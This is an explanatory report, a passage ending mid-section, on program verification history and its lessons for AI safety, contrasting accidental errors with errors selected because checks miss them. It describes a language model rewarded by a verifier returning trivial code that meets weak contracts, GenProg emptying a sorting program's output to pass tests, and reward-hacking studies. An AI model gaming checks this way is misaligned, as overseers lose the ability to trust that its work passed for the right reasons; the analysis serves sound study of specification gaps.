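# Accidental and Adversarial Error in Program Verification and AI Safety

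## What a program proof establishes, and what critics said it could not

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, but for most of that time it remained a specialty because the proofs were long and only experts could construct them. That has changed now that AI systems write programs and proofs in large quantities. Some researchers also hope to use proof to guarantee the safety of AI systems themselves. Both developments revive an early objection that a proof is only as good as the specification it uses.

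The objection depends on distinguishing a program's purpose, its specification, the program itself, and the proof. The purpose is what the people who commissioned the program want from it, which they usually state informally, in conversation or a few pages of prose. The specification puts some version of that purpose into a formal language. The program is the text that a computer translates and runs. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the program's text to the conclusion that the program meets the specification. It does not show that the specification matches the purpose.

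### A small program and its proof

Suppose a school wants to know how many buses to hire for an outing. A programmer takes this to be a matter of division and writes a program that divides x pupils by y seats per bus, using repeated subtraction:

```
q := 0
r := x
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

A common form of specification, as McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, describes it, assumes some relation among the variables when the program starts and asserts another when it stops. Programmers call the assumption a precondition and the assertion a postcondition. Here they might be:

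- Precondition: x and y are whole numbers, x ≥ 0 and y > 0.
- Postcondition: x = q·y + r, and 0 ≤ r < y.

In words, q is the number of buses the pupils fill completely and r is the number of pupils left over.

The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the computer reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. It holds at the start, when q is 0 and r is x, because x = 0·y + x and the precondition supplies x ≥ 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which preserves the equation because (q + 1)·y + (r − y) equals q·y + r. The pass happens only if r ≥ y, so r − y is not negative. The loop stops only when r < y, and the invariant together with r < y is the postcondition. The loop does stop, because y > 0 makes r smaller on every pass and r cannot fall below zero. The precondition rules out y = 0 because the loop would then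 run forever. McCarthy traces this style of argument to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved one small program correct, and to Robert Floyd, who gave the method its general form in 1967.

Suppose the school enters 100 pupils and 40 seats per bus. The program returns q = 2 and r = 20. If the school hires two buses, 20 pupils have no seat. The proof correctly shows that the program meets its specification for every permitted input, but the programmer specified ordinary division and the school needed the quotient rounded up.

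### Verification, validation and testing

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. The bus program passes verification but fails validation. According to *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009), W. D. Maurer made the same distinction in 1979 when he wrote that a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other. Working programmers knew the distinction from experience. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer of statistical and econometric software divided software errors into implementation bugs and specification errors, and could not recall a single case in ten years where a correctness proof would have been useful.

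The usual alternative to proof is testing, in which a tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Testing checks only the inputs that are tried. If x and y are 32-bit signed integers, the precondition admits about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 146 years. The proof above covers every pair in one paragraph. McCarthy saw the whole goal of verification as replacing testing with proof, so that programmers would stop trying their programs on cases and instead debug a proof that a computer could check.

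Unlike the proof, a test produces a result that people tend to judge against the program's purpose. Anyone who tries 100 pupils and 40 seats and thinks about the answer will probably notice that two buses are too few. A test also runs the actual program on an actual machine, whereas a proof rests on assumptions about both. McCarthy listed ways these assumptions could be wrong: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe it, and the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) or the program that checks the proof may contain errors. More verification is the remedy for most of these, and the proof checker in particular is a single program, so people can put a great deal of effort into getting it right. His last item was that the specification may not describe what the customer wanted, and for this he could offer only "redundant specifications", which state a requirement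 in more than one way.

A proof about a model of a program, rather than about its text, also assumes that the model matches the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, warn that when an AI system translates source code into a proof language, the result is an interpretation of the code. If the translation drops an error path, proofs about the translation still pass. On their account, a proof checker does not establish whether the model matches the implementation or whether the specification matches what people want.

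### The disputes of 1979 and 1988–89

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, the best-known critics of program verification, began with mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that formal deduction has little to do with why mathematicians believe theorems, since mathematicians almost never write a fully formal deduction. They described a proof as a message that its author tries on colleagues and circulates in draft. Referees then read it, and other mathematicians rework it, generalise it and use it in their own fields. This process gradually builds confidence in the proof, and it also exposes errors. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, for example, stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

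They argued that proofs about programs could never go through such a process because nobody would read them. They pictured a programmer feeding 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and getting back 20,000 lines of verification. For any program of real size and complexity, they predicted, "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" They also denied that proofs of small algorithms would eventually add up to proofs of large systems. Production software consists largely of patches, user interfaces and error messages, and its specifications are enormous and keep changing; the payroll of the French National Railroad alone involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Their two other objections concerned how specifications arise from informal requirements and whether those specifications stay independent of the program.

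The critics also argued that trust in proofs could do harm. They described a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that its eventual failure is massive. Their example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to come with a proof.

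Leslie Lamport, one of the computer scientists who replied, did not believe that a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. Maurer's reply, which Asperti and colleagues also quote, seems stronger. He observed that programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and that they could come to trust a verifier in the same way. De Millo and his co-authors explained well how people come to accept arguments that only people can check, but their account does not carry over easily to arguments that a machine can check line by line.

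The philosopher James Fetzer thought they had misunderstood proof, but he was equally pessimistic about verification for a different reason. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee the physical events that a program causes when it runs on a machine. Logic can prove that the loop above leaves q at 2 when x is 100 and y is 40, but whether a particular laptop then displays a 2 depends on its circuits and power supply. Fetzer was disputing a well-known sentence by C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one could in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program from its text by "purely deductive reasoning".

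Ten verification researchers replied in March 1989 with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and rebuked the editors for printing it. Their main substantive argument was that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about a program's execution on hardware, and many technical papers had carefully stated the limits of what proofs show. In his reply, printed with the letter, Fetzer maintained that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such a promise in substance, if not in those words. He denied having called verification useless and said he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program performs.

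The two sides disagreed less than their insults suggested, as the logician Jon Barwise said that autumn in his survey of the quarrel, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989). He pointed out that a theorem about a computer is a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer. Whether the model fits the machine is usually an empirical question, as it is wherever people apply mathematics to the world. Fetzer was therefore right that deduction alone cannot establish how the hardware will behave, but this counts against verification no more than it counts against the equations engineers use for bridges. Barwise also noticed that the defenders, by presenting verification as an empirical science, had given up Hoare's original position without saying so.

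In *Fetzer* (2019), the safety engineer Peter Ladkin later gave a much shorter answer to the claim that verification is impossible. He remarks that a single step of logic proves that any program, including one that runs on real hardware, meets a specification logically equivalent to "true", since such a specification excludes nothing. The example refutes the claim as stated, but it also shows how easy a proof becomes when the specification places no requirements on the program.

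The forecast that large verifications would never succeed was wrong, although they were still rare when Lipton looked back on the 1979 paper with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists the proof of CompCert, a realistic C compiler, under 2005, and Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a proof that it meets its specification on every input. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

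De Millo and colleagues were right that no one is going to read 180 million lines of proof, but a proof checker can check them. Until recently the main obstacle was the labour of writing such proofs. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the website of Dafny, a programming language built for verification, puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. If an AI model writes the proofs, people have less work to do, and the model need not be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model produces nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

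EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs of October 2026 cover 239 entry points into the libraries, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, they show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is valuable because attackers exploit memory errors. But a program can meet all these conditions and still compute the wrong answer, and the bus program would be an example.

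### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious current proposal would apply the same method to AI systems and their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
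- a verifier, which supplies a certificate, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee has to be quantitative. The strongest form is a proof that, given the model, the system will meet the specification on all inputs. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as the verifier uses more computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk a society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. They favour the approach because they think tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system.

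Two of these parts have counterparts in the bus example, where the postcondition was the specification and the loop argument was the proof. The division program needed no world model, since its specification referred only to the program's variables. McCarthy had already seen in 1989 that many programs are not like that. He imagined a program that directs landings at an airport. Its specification might require it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway, and one can check that from the program's text. Or the specification might require that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and whether pilots obey. He wrote that whether the program meets this second requirement becomes a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

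A world model is a theory of this kind on a far larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and to overestimate those effects where possible. The specification is also harder to write. One of their examples is the requirement that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Stating this formally requires definitions of both "harm" and "cause". They grant that neither is easy to formalise in general, and they count the gap between what developers specify and what developers intend among the central reasons to worry about advanced AI.

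## Accidental and adversarial error defined

A specification that doesn't capture its purpose does harm only when someone produces a program that satisfies the specification but doesn't serve the purpose. The likelihood of this depends on how the program is produced. An honest programmer writes such a program through bad luck or misunderstanding, whereas a search that rewards such programs may find one no matter how rare they are.

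Suppose the school's programmer has noticed the rounding mistake and rewritten the postcondition. It now has two clauses: x ≤ q·y, so that q buses have seats for everyone, and (q − 1)·y < x, so that one bus fewer would not. An obvious program starts q at 0 and adds 1 until q·y is at least x. For 100 pupils and 40 seats it gives three buses. But this program meets the specification too:

```
x := 0
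q := 0
```

The program sets both the number of pupils, x, and the number of buses to zero. When it stops, 0 ≤ 0·y and −y < 0, so both clauses of the postcondition hold for every permitted input. The postcondition describes only the variables' final values, so the program may change x. Requiring x and y to keep their starting values would rule this out. A programmer could easily omit that requirement, because nobody trying to count buses would overwrite the number of pupils.

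### Three sets of programs

Let S be the set of programs that satisfy the specification and P the set that serve the purpose. The specification gap, G, is the set of programs in S but not in P, and it includes the two-line program. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI models turn informal problem statements into formal specifications, calls a specification sound if every program that meets it is correct in the informal sense, which means G is empty. It calls a specification complete if every correct program meets it. An incomplete specification creates extra work because some correct programs fail to verify, but an unsound one lets incorrect programs through.

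Whether a program belongs to S also depends on the proof's model of the machine and its surroundings. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) therefore distinguishes a requirement gap, between the stated requirement and what people intend, from a model gap, between the modelled environment and the real one. One of its examples is a key-value store, a simple database that stores each value under a name. The requirement omitted storing arbitrary values, which was a requirement gap. The evaluation used only predictable values, which was a model gap because real users store anything. Programs that exploit either gap belong to G.

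Now take an honest author whose attempts follow some probability distribution D. Write D(S) for the probability that an attempt satisfies the specification and D(G) for the probability that it falls in the gap. If the author keeps trying until an attempt passes, the chance that the passing program is a bad one is

q = D(G) / D(S).

If each attempt is a fresh draw from D, the number of earlier failures makes no difference. Kleppmann argues that a language model can safely produce nonsense because the checker will reject it, but his argument depends on each draw being fresh. If the model learns from its rejections, D changes, possibly in favour of G.

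Honesty does not guarantee a small q. Under the original bus specification, q was nearly 1 because any program that met it without tampering with x or y rounded down. A hard task also raises q. D(S) is the sum of D(G) and the probability that a program is both acceptable and right, so if right programs are rare, an acceptable program is probably wrong.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch*, measured something close to this for software that repairs other software, with a test suite in place of a specification. They took 69 real defects in eight open-source applications and examined the patches that two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, could generate. These included no correct patch for 45 of the defects, and at most four for any defect. Wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes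 by a thousand to one. For the programming language PHP, whose test suite had at least ten times as many cases as any other application's, the ratio was only tens to one.

A passing patch picked at random would therefore nearly always have been wrong. The standard versions of SPR and Prophet did much better. Of the 19 defects for which they could generate a correct patch, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 and Prophet's for 15. SPR tried patches in an order its designers had worked out by hand, and Prophet used an order learned from successful human repairs. Since the tests were the same, the improvement came from D.

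If a searcher can examine every program and wants a member of G, its success depends only on whether G is empty, not on D.

Real adversaries have limited time and fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that q is one in a million, that a generator produces n passing candidates independently, and that a selection step picks a member of G whenever there is one. The chance of ending up with a bad program is then

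1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

which is about 0.1% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 1,000,000. Without the selection step it stays at one in a million for every n. Weaker selection has a weaker effect. If the selector is w times as likely to choose any given member of G as any given good program, the chance in a large pool approaches wq/(1 − q + wq), which is about one in a thousand for w = 1,000 and one half for w = 1,000,000.

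The selection rule need not mention G. A rule that prefers the shortest passing program would choose the two-line bus program over the loop.

Assuming independence can mislead in either direction. Candidates from a single AI model tend to resemble one another, so a million of them may amount to far fewer than a million separate tries. But a searcher that can use the specification as a guide may not need many tries. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) gives an AI model an informal task, a deliberately weakened formal contract and some examples of wrong programs. It then asks directly for a member of G, in the form of a short expression that verifies under the contract but violates the intended behaviour.

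An accidental error is a fault whose location does not depend on where the checks are weak, and an adversarial error is a fault selected because the checks miss it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a stronger check. If the school's programmer had specified rounding up from the start, the division program would have contained the same fault and failed verification. But a searcher who learns that x must keep its value looks for a different fault that the stronger check would still miss.

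*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) contains both ways of judging a check. DeMillo and Lipton, two of its authors, had argued against program verification the year before. Their own method, mutation testing, makes many small changes to a program and requires test inputs that distinguish each changed version from the original. It relies on an assumption about D that they called the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one.

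They then ran "beat the system" experiments on 11 faulty programs. An expert who knew all the errors tried to choose test inputs that would satisfy the method and leave the errors hidden. This worked for 5 of the 25 errors. Budd and his co-authors concluded only that they could not guarantee the discovery of those five, not that ordinary users would miss them.

### Random failure and malicious opponents

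Designers of reliable computers had to decide how badly a broken part might behave. Lamport, Shostak and Pease made the most pessimistic choice in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their example, generals surrounding an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who may do anything. The generals stand for processors, and "loyal" means only that a processor is not faulty.

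If the messages are oral, so that a traitor can alter what he passes on, agreement is possible only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Three generals therefore cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying. With four generals, each lieutenant can take the majority of three reports, which lets the loyal generals agree despite one traitor.

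Engineers now call a fault of this unrestricted kind Byzantine. A proof that a system tolerates m such faults covers every behaviour of the m faulty parts, whether the cause is a loose wire or an attacker. In the terms used above, it shows that nothing those parts can do lies in G. The difference between chance and malice still matters for the assumption that at most m parts are faulty. Independent breakdowns seldom affect many processors at once, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one processor can exploit it in every other processor that runs the same software.

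The paper also has a version with signed messages, in which Lamport and colleagues treat the two cases separately. In their scheme for random malfunctions, a processor holds a secret odd number K smaller than P, where P is a power of two. It signs a numerical message M with the remainder of M·K divided by P. A processor that malfunctions at random produces the right signature with probability 1/P. If P is 2⁶⁴, that is about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

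An intelligent enemy can do far better by calculating the secret K from a signed message. Suppose P = 16, K = 5 and M = 3, which gives the signature 15. The enemy sees the message 3 and the signature 15, and looks for a number that undoes multiplication by 3. That number is 11, because 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16. Multiplying 15 by 11 gives 165, which leaves remainder 5, the value of K. The enemy can now sign any message, and the calculation is almost as quick when P is 2⁶⁴. For protection against an intelligent enemy, Lamport and his co-authors refer the reader to cryptography.

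*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes what happens when designers underestimate such an opponent. It covers cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which people or machines identify themselves over a network. The paper compares a network under an adversary's control to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". It calls this Satan's computer, in contrast to Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

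One of their examples was a protocol that Needham had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice and Bob each send the other a random number, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it, and each proves their identity by returning the other's number. In the attack, Alice begins an ordinary session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks Alice is starting a session with him. Bob replies with his own number, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's reply, decrypts it and sends the number back to him. Charlie then passes the number to Bob, who accepts it as proof that he is talking to Alice.

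Line noise would practically never produce this sequence, and Gavin Lowe pointed it out only after seventeen years. No one could have predicted it from a long record of reliable service among honest users. The fix was to include the parties' names in the messages.

### Where an adversary can stand

Charlie could only choose what to send under a protocol that others had written, which is the weakest of four positions an adversary can occupy. An adversary in this position has to find a fault that somebody else made, usually by accident. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but did not link it to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put another customer's account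 number on his own card and withdrew money with his own PIN. He deliberately chose an input that exploited the designers' accidental error. A proof that covers every input rules out such attacks, except where the specification or the model has a gap.

An adversary may also run a program on the same system. This gives the adversary access to things an outsider cannot reach, such as shared memory, the timing of other programs and the permissions of whoever started the program. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes a family of flaws that depend on this access. A system checks a value, a second program changes it, and the system then uses the changed value. The code that makes the check may be correct when it runs alone, so a proof that assumes it runs alone will succeed.

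The third position is that of the developer, who chooses the program itself. A programmer could add one condition to a cash machine's software that makes 9999 work as the PIN for every card. Developers may also influence the specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the automatic production of verified software into generating a specification from the user's request, generating code, and generating a proof. An adversary who controls the first step can write a specification with a hole in it instead of searching for one in S. Landwehr and colleagues thought malicious flaws in specifications relatively unlikely because people normally review specifications extensively. That reason is weaker when an AI model writes the specification and the only automatic check is for syntax and type errors, since passing this check does not show that the specification matches what the user wanted.

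Finally, an adversary may write the proof. The argument so far depends on the checker accepting only programs in S. If the checker has a flaw, someone who chooses the proof can make it accept a program that does not meet the specification, and even a perfect specification gives no protection. A generator that supplies both the program and its proof holds both the third and fourth positions.

### Whether adversarial error needs intent

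Computer security has usually sorted flaws by motive. Landwehr and colleagues classified 50 published flaws by how, when and where they entered the system. In classifying how flaws entered, they separated inadvertent flaws from intentional ones, which they divided into malicious and nonmalicious. They made these distinctions because the remedies differ. More code review and testing should reduce flaws if most are accidental, but are much less likely to help if most are malicious. In that case, an organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and pay for penetration testing, in which experts try to break in.

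They admitted that intention is "tricky" to characterise. A remote debugging feature may be added deliberately, for a harmless purpose, and still let an intruder in. They classed covert channels as intentional flaws because these channels arise from resource sharing that designers intend, although by definition nobody creates the channels on purpose.

Classifying errors by selection gives the same result as their classification for the careless programmer, whose slips fall wherever attention lapses. The slips that survive testing all lie where the tests missed them, but any filter has this effect, and q already accounts for it.

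The lazy programmer who codes to the tests is harder to classify. Given a test with 100 pupils, 40 seats and the answer 3, this programmer writes a line that returns 3 for exactly those inputs, then adds another line for the next test. The faults shift as the tests change, so they are adversarial errors, although the programmer means the school no harm. The later taxonomy in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) has a class for faults that are deliberate but not malicious, and also allows for incompetence. The class fits imperfectly, because Avižienis and colleagues describe the people who introduce such faults as not realising that their decision was a fault, whereas the lazy programmer does realise it.

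An optimiser has no motive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, a system that repairs programs by imitating evolution, in which variants that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. The researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counted as being in order. Similarly, in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model rewarded for passing a verifier returned trivial code that met weak formal contracts.

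Nobody meant to sabotage the sorting program, so hiring trustworthy staff would not have helped, and a classification by motive would call the empty list inadvertent. The advice for inadvertent errors is more review and testing, and some of that advice holds up. In the cases that *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects, researchers who kept correcting the score or forbidding particular tricks did eventually get good programs. But each correction set off a new search for whatever the score still missed, whereas correcting a careless programmer's slips does not.

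Under the definition by selection, GenProg's program is an adversarial error. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) takes a similar view of AI models that learn to please their users: "The training signal itself acts as the adversary." However, the paper uses the word "adversarial" more narrowly than this report does. It counts an agent that extracts the expected answers from the checking program as adversarial, but has a different category for solutions that meet the letter of a specification and violate its intent. In this report, both are adversarial errors if a search favoured them because they passed.

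People can look for holes in a specification without intending harm. The prompt that asks a model for programs that pass verification but misbehave is part of an effort to expose incomplete specifications so that people can repair them.

Motive still matters, because a saboteur cares which member of G gets through. The first real use would have exposed GenProg's empty list. A saboteur would prefer a program that sorts correctly on every input anyone is likely to try but fails on one the saboteur controls. For the same q, the expected damage may therefore be much greater, and the fault may stay hidden longer.

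If a saboteur knows nothing about the checks, the definition classes the fault they plant as accidental, because they put it where it would do most damage, regardless of where the checks are weak. "Accidental" is a poor word for sabotage, but treating the fault this way gives a reasonable estimate of how likely a check is to catch it. If a check catches nine in ten ordinary faults of that type in that part of the program, it should catch about nine in ten of this saboteur's. The estimate no longer holds if the saboteur knows the checks. Landwehr and colleagues made the same point about code review when they warned that a programmer who is aware of the review process may well be able to disguise the flaws.

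## Whether the earlier debates assumed honest programmers

Writers on program verification in the 1970s and 1980s rarely stated what they assumed about programmers' motives. Some arguments hold no matter who wrote the program, so silence about sabotage does not show that an argument depends on honest programmers. A better test is whether the argument would still hold if a hostile programmer had written the program.

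### The 1979 article and its letters

De Millo and colleagues described production software as a mass of patches and ad hoc constructions, written to specifications that change daily or hourly. Even in mathematics, they wrote, discredited theorems are seldom the work of crackpots or incompetents. They told of an American and a Japanese group who reached contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs to look for mistakes. Neither group found one, and a third group's proof later supported the Americans. The two groups were eager to find fault with each other's proofs, but all the authors believed what they had written.

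"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" mentions sabotage once. To show how unpredictably programs respond to changes, it cites folklore about "pranks and acts of vandalism that frustrated the perpetrators by remaining forever undetected". Those vandals wanted their changes to be noticed, whereas a spy who plants a trap door (a hidden way past a system's controls) wants it to go unnoticed.

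De Millo and his co-authors came closer to considering adversarial error when they argued that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. In practice, a programmer whose program fails will change it with the specification in mind, or somebody will change the specification in light of the program. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that either is right. A hostile programmer could use knowledge of the specification to look for what it leaves out, but they did not make this argument. They thought repeated changes were a normal part of design, and objected only to the confidence that verifiers placed in the result.

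Their practical advice does assume that programmers are honest. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, rather than perfection. An engineer can accept a small chance that a bridge will fail, since nobody aims the wind at its weakest girder. But a program with a trap door may run for years without trouble, and so count as highly reliable, until someone who knows about the trap door uses it.

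*Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article, printed eleven letters about it that November. Two of them, from Pomerantz and Glazer, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, only praise it. None of the letters mentions malice, and neither does the authors' response.

Some of the letters still assume that programmers are honest. Richard Hill, the developer of statistical software who divided errors into implementation bugs and specification errors, believed that adequate testing would always find the serious bugs and that users would very quickly discover the specification errors. He said he would much rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. That choice is sensible only if the bugs are accidents rather than ones chosen by a thief. Users are also unlikely to report a fault that somebody deliberately hid from them.

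Other correspondents asked who would verify the verifier. Harvey Abramson imagined running an automatic verifier on itself and wondered why anyone should believe the answer "Verified". He worried that the run might never end or might lead to a paradox, but he did not consider that the author might have written the verifier to approve itself. Joshua Turner pointed out that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, liable to the usual programming errors. Lamport joked that the ACM's rules for publishing programs treated them all as "innocent until proven guilty", but by guilty he meant only incorrect.

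Maurer's letter came closest to describing a search for loopholes. He compared bugs in verified programs to the tactics of labour unions that could not call a strike and instead asked their members to "work to rules", obeying every rule so slavishly that work slowed down. He wrote that bugs in verified programs should be of this kind, and gave the example of a program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had told it not to.

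The union members in the comparison are adversaries, since they deliberately follow the rules in a way that defeats the purpose of the rules. In the example, the error is accidental. Somebody forgot to forbid cheques for zero, and the program sends one without anybody having looked for the omission. Maurer had noticed that a specification can permit absurd behaviour, and he expected people to run into it by accident.

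Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 if someone explained to him informally how it worked. A dishonest explanation could influence what he decided to prove, though it could not make an invalid proof valid.

### Fetzer and his critics

Fetzer argues in *Program verification* that deduction cannot guarantee a program's performance. If he is right, this applies to a saboteur's program as much as to anyone else's, so his argument did not need to assume honest programmers.

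*Editorial Process Verification*, a reply to Fetzer by ten researchers, relied somewhat on the assumption that programmers are honest. It described the aim of formal methods as trustworthy systems, meaning systems whose developers will stand before the public and take responsibility for the consequences of using them. This standard is reasonable for people who might be careless or overconfident, but a saboteur who expects nobody to find the trap door could easily meet it.

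Fetzer's reply discussed weapons but not adversaries. He described cruise missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, and suggested that his critics might like to accompany the missiles and verify the new programs as they appeared. This is an early example of a machine as the generator, the producer of the program being examined. But Fetzer was asking whether anyone could verify such programs in time, not whether the missile's software might tend to select programs that passed a check for the wrong reasons.

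The bibliography in Philosophy of Computer Science's *Can Programs Be Verified?* lists more than a dozen letters about the dispute sent to the journal in 1989. In a summary for an online discussion group, Fetzer (1990) divided the dispute into two questions, neither of which concerns what the programmer was trying to do. The logical question was whether a proof guarantees a program's performance or gives only inconclusive evidence about it. The methodological question was whether programmers should use proof as their only method. One participant who replied thought this was a really good summary of the substance of the debate.

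### Hostile programs in military computing

Computer security had started from the opposite assumption more than a decade earlier. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces that assumption to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Different users' programs and data were now in main memory at the same time. At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified communications, said that programs "must be considered to be hostile", so stopping one program from accidentally overwriting another's memory was not enough to protect secrets.

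A system therefore had to prevent unauthorised reading as well as writing. Some commercial machines blocked only writing, because reading another program's memory by mistake does not damage that program. Peters also wanted the most critical part of the operating system, the code that takes control back from a user's program, to be free of error "for all possible inputs and timing". He proposed to keep that code small and test it well.

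Testing soon looked inadequate. In 1972, an Air Force study reported that teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded whenever they tried. Roger Schell, the officer who had commissioned the study, pointed out that even a system that survived such an attack might only have faced an unimaginative team. He wanted evaluators to check the system against a mathematical model of security, so that they would not have to guess what an attacker might try. In 1979 he told an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed the model would resist even "clever attacks that the kernel designers never contemplated". Proof appealed to Schell because he expected an intelligent opponent, whereas De Millo and his co-authors were considering whether it was worth the effort for payroll systems.

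Military funding followed in the 1970s. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, agencies responsible for secure computing gave a series of grants to SRI International, a research institute in California. SRI used the grants to develop its verification methods, and from 1973 it applied these to an entire operating system. The formal specification filled 400 pages, but by 1980 the team was joking that the project's initials, PSOS, might stand for "potentially" rather than "provably secure operating system". Stephen Walker, who ran the Defense Department's computer security programme, said that year that supporting verification was the programme's main technical activity. The government also classed some theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment for export control.

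Funding alone is weak evidence of what researchers assumed. The US Army Research Office partly funded the 1979 paper attacking verification, and its authors traced their ideas to discussions at a Defense Department conference in 1976. The grants to SRI are stronger evidence because they were meant to produce systems that hostile programs could not defeat.

### The same people in both debates

At least three of the ten who signed the 1989 letter had worked on such systems. Peter Neumann was a leader of the SRI project. Donald Good had developed Gypsy, a verification system that one early security project used on a program of more than 4,000 lines. Richard Kemmerer had helped specify and verify a security kernel at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), and had published on covert channels, which let a program leak information without breaking the formal rules.

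The 1979 article has a similar link. Gerald Popek was first author on the design notes for Euclid, the language that De Millo and his co-authors ridiculed, and he was also working on the UCLA kernel. Lamport wrote his letter from SRI. Yet when De Millo and his co-authors listed the critical applications that verifiers thought worth the effort, they named air-traffic control, missile systems and space exploration, but not secure operating systems.

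The ten signatories of 1989 did not mention security either, although their reading list included papers on it. They recommended three issues of the newsletter *Software Engineering Notes* that carried papers from verification workshops. The July 1980 issue contained Walker's paper on verification and trusted computer systems, and the August 1985 issue had one on verification for the government's highest security rating.

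Those who replied to Fetzer may have left security out because he had raised a question of logic. Secrecy may also have contributed. Researchers with NSA grants could not openly name the agency as their funder, which made their connection to it harder for outsiders to see.

The premise that the older debates treated errors as honest mistakes therefore fits the public controversy, whose main participants discussed accidents and gave some advice that works only for accidents. The premise does not fit program verification as a whole, because security researchers assumed that programs could be hostile, and security was the leading early application of formal verification in the United States, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger.

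### Hostile authors of verified code

The programs that Peters called hostile belonged to users. Other people wrote the operating system that had to contain those programs, and researchers hoped to verify that system. So a narrower version of the premise might still hold, namely that the security community expected attacks on verified code but did not expect the code's author to search the specification for loopholes.

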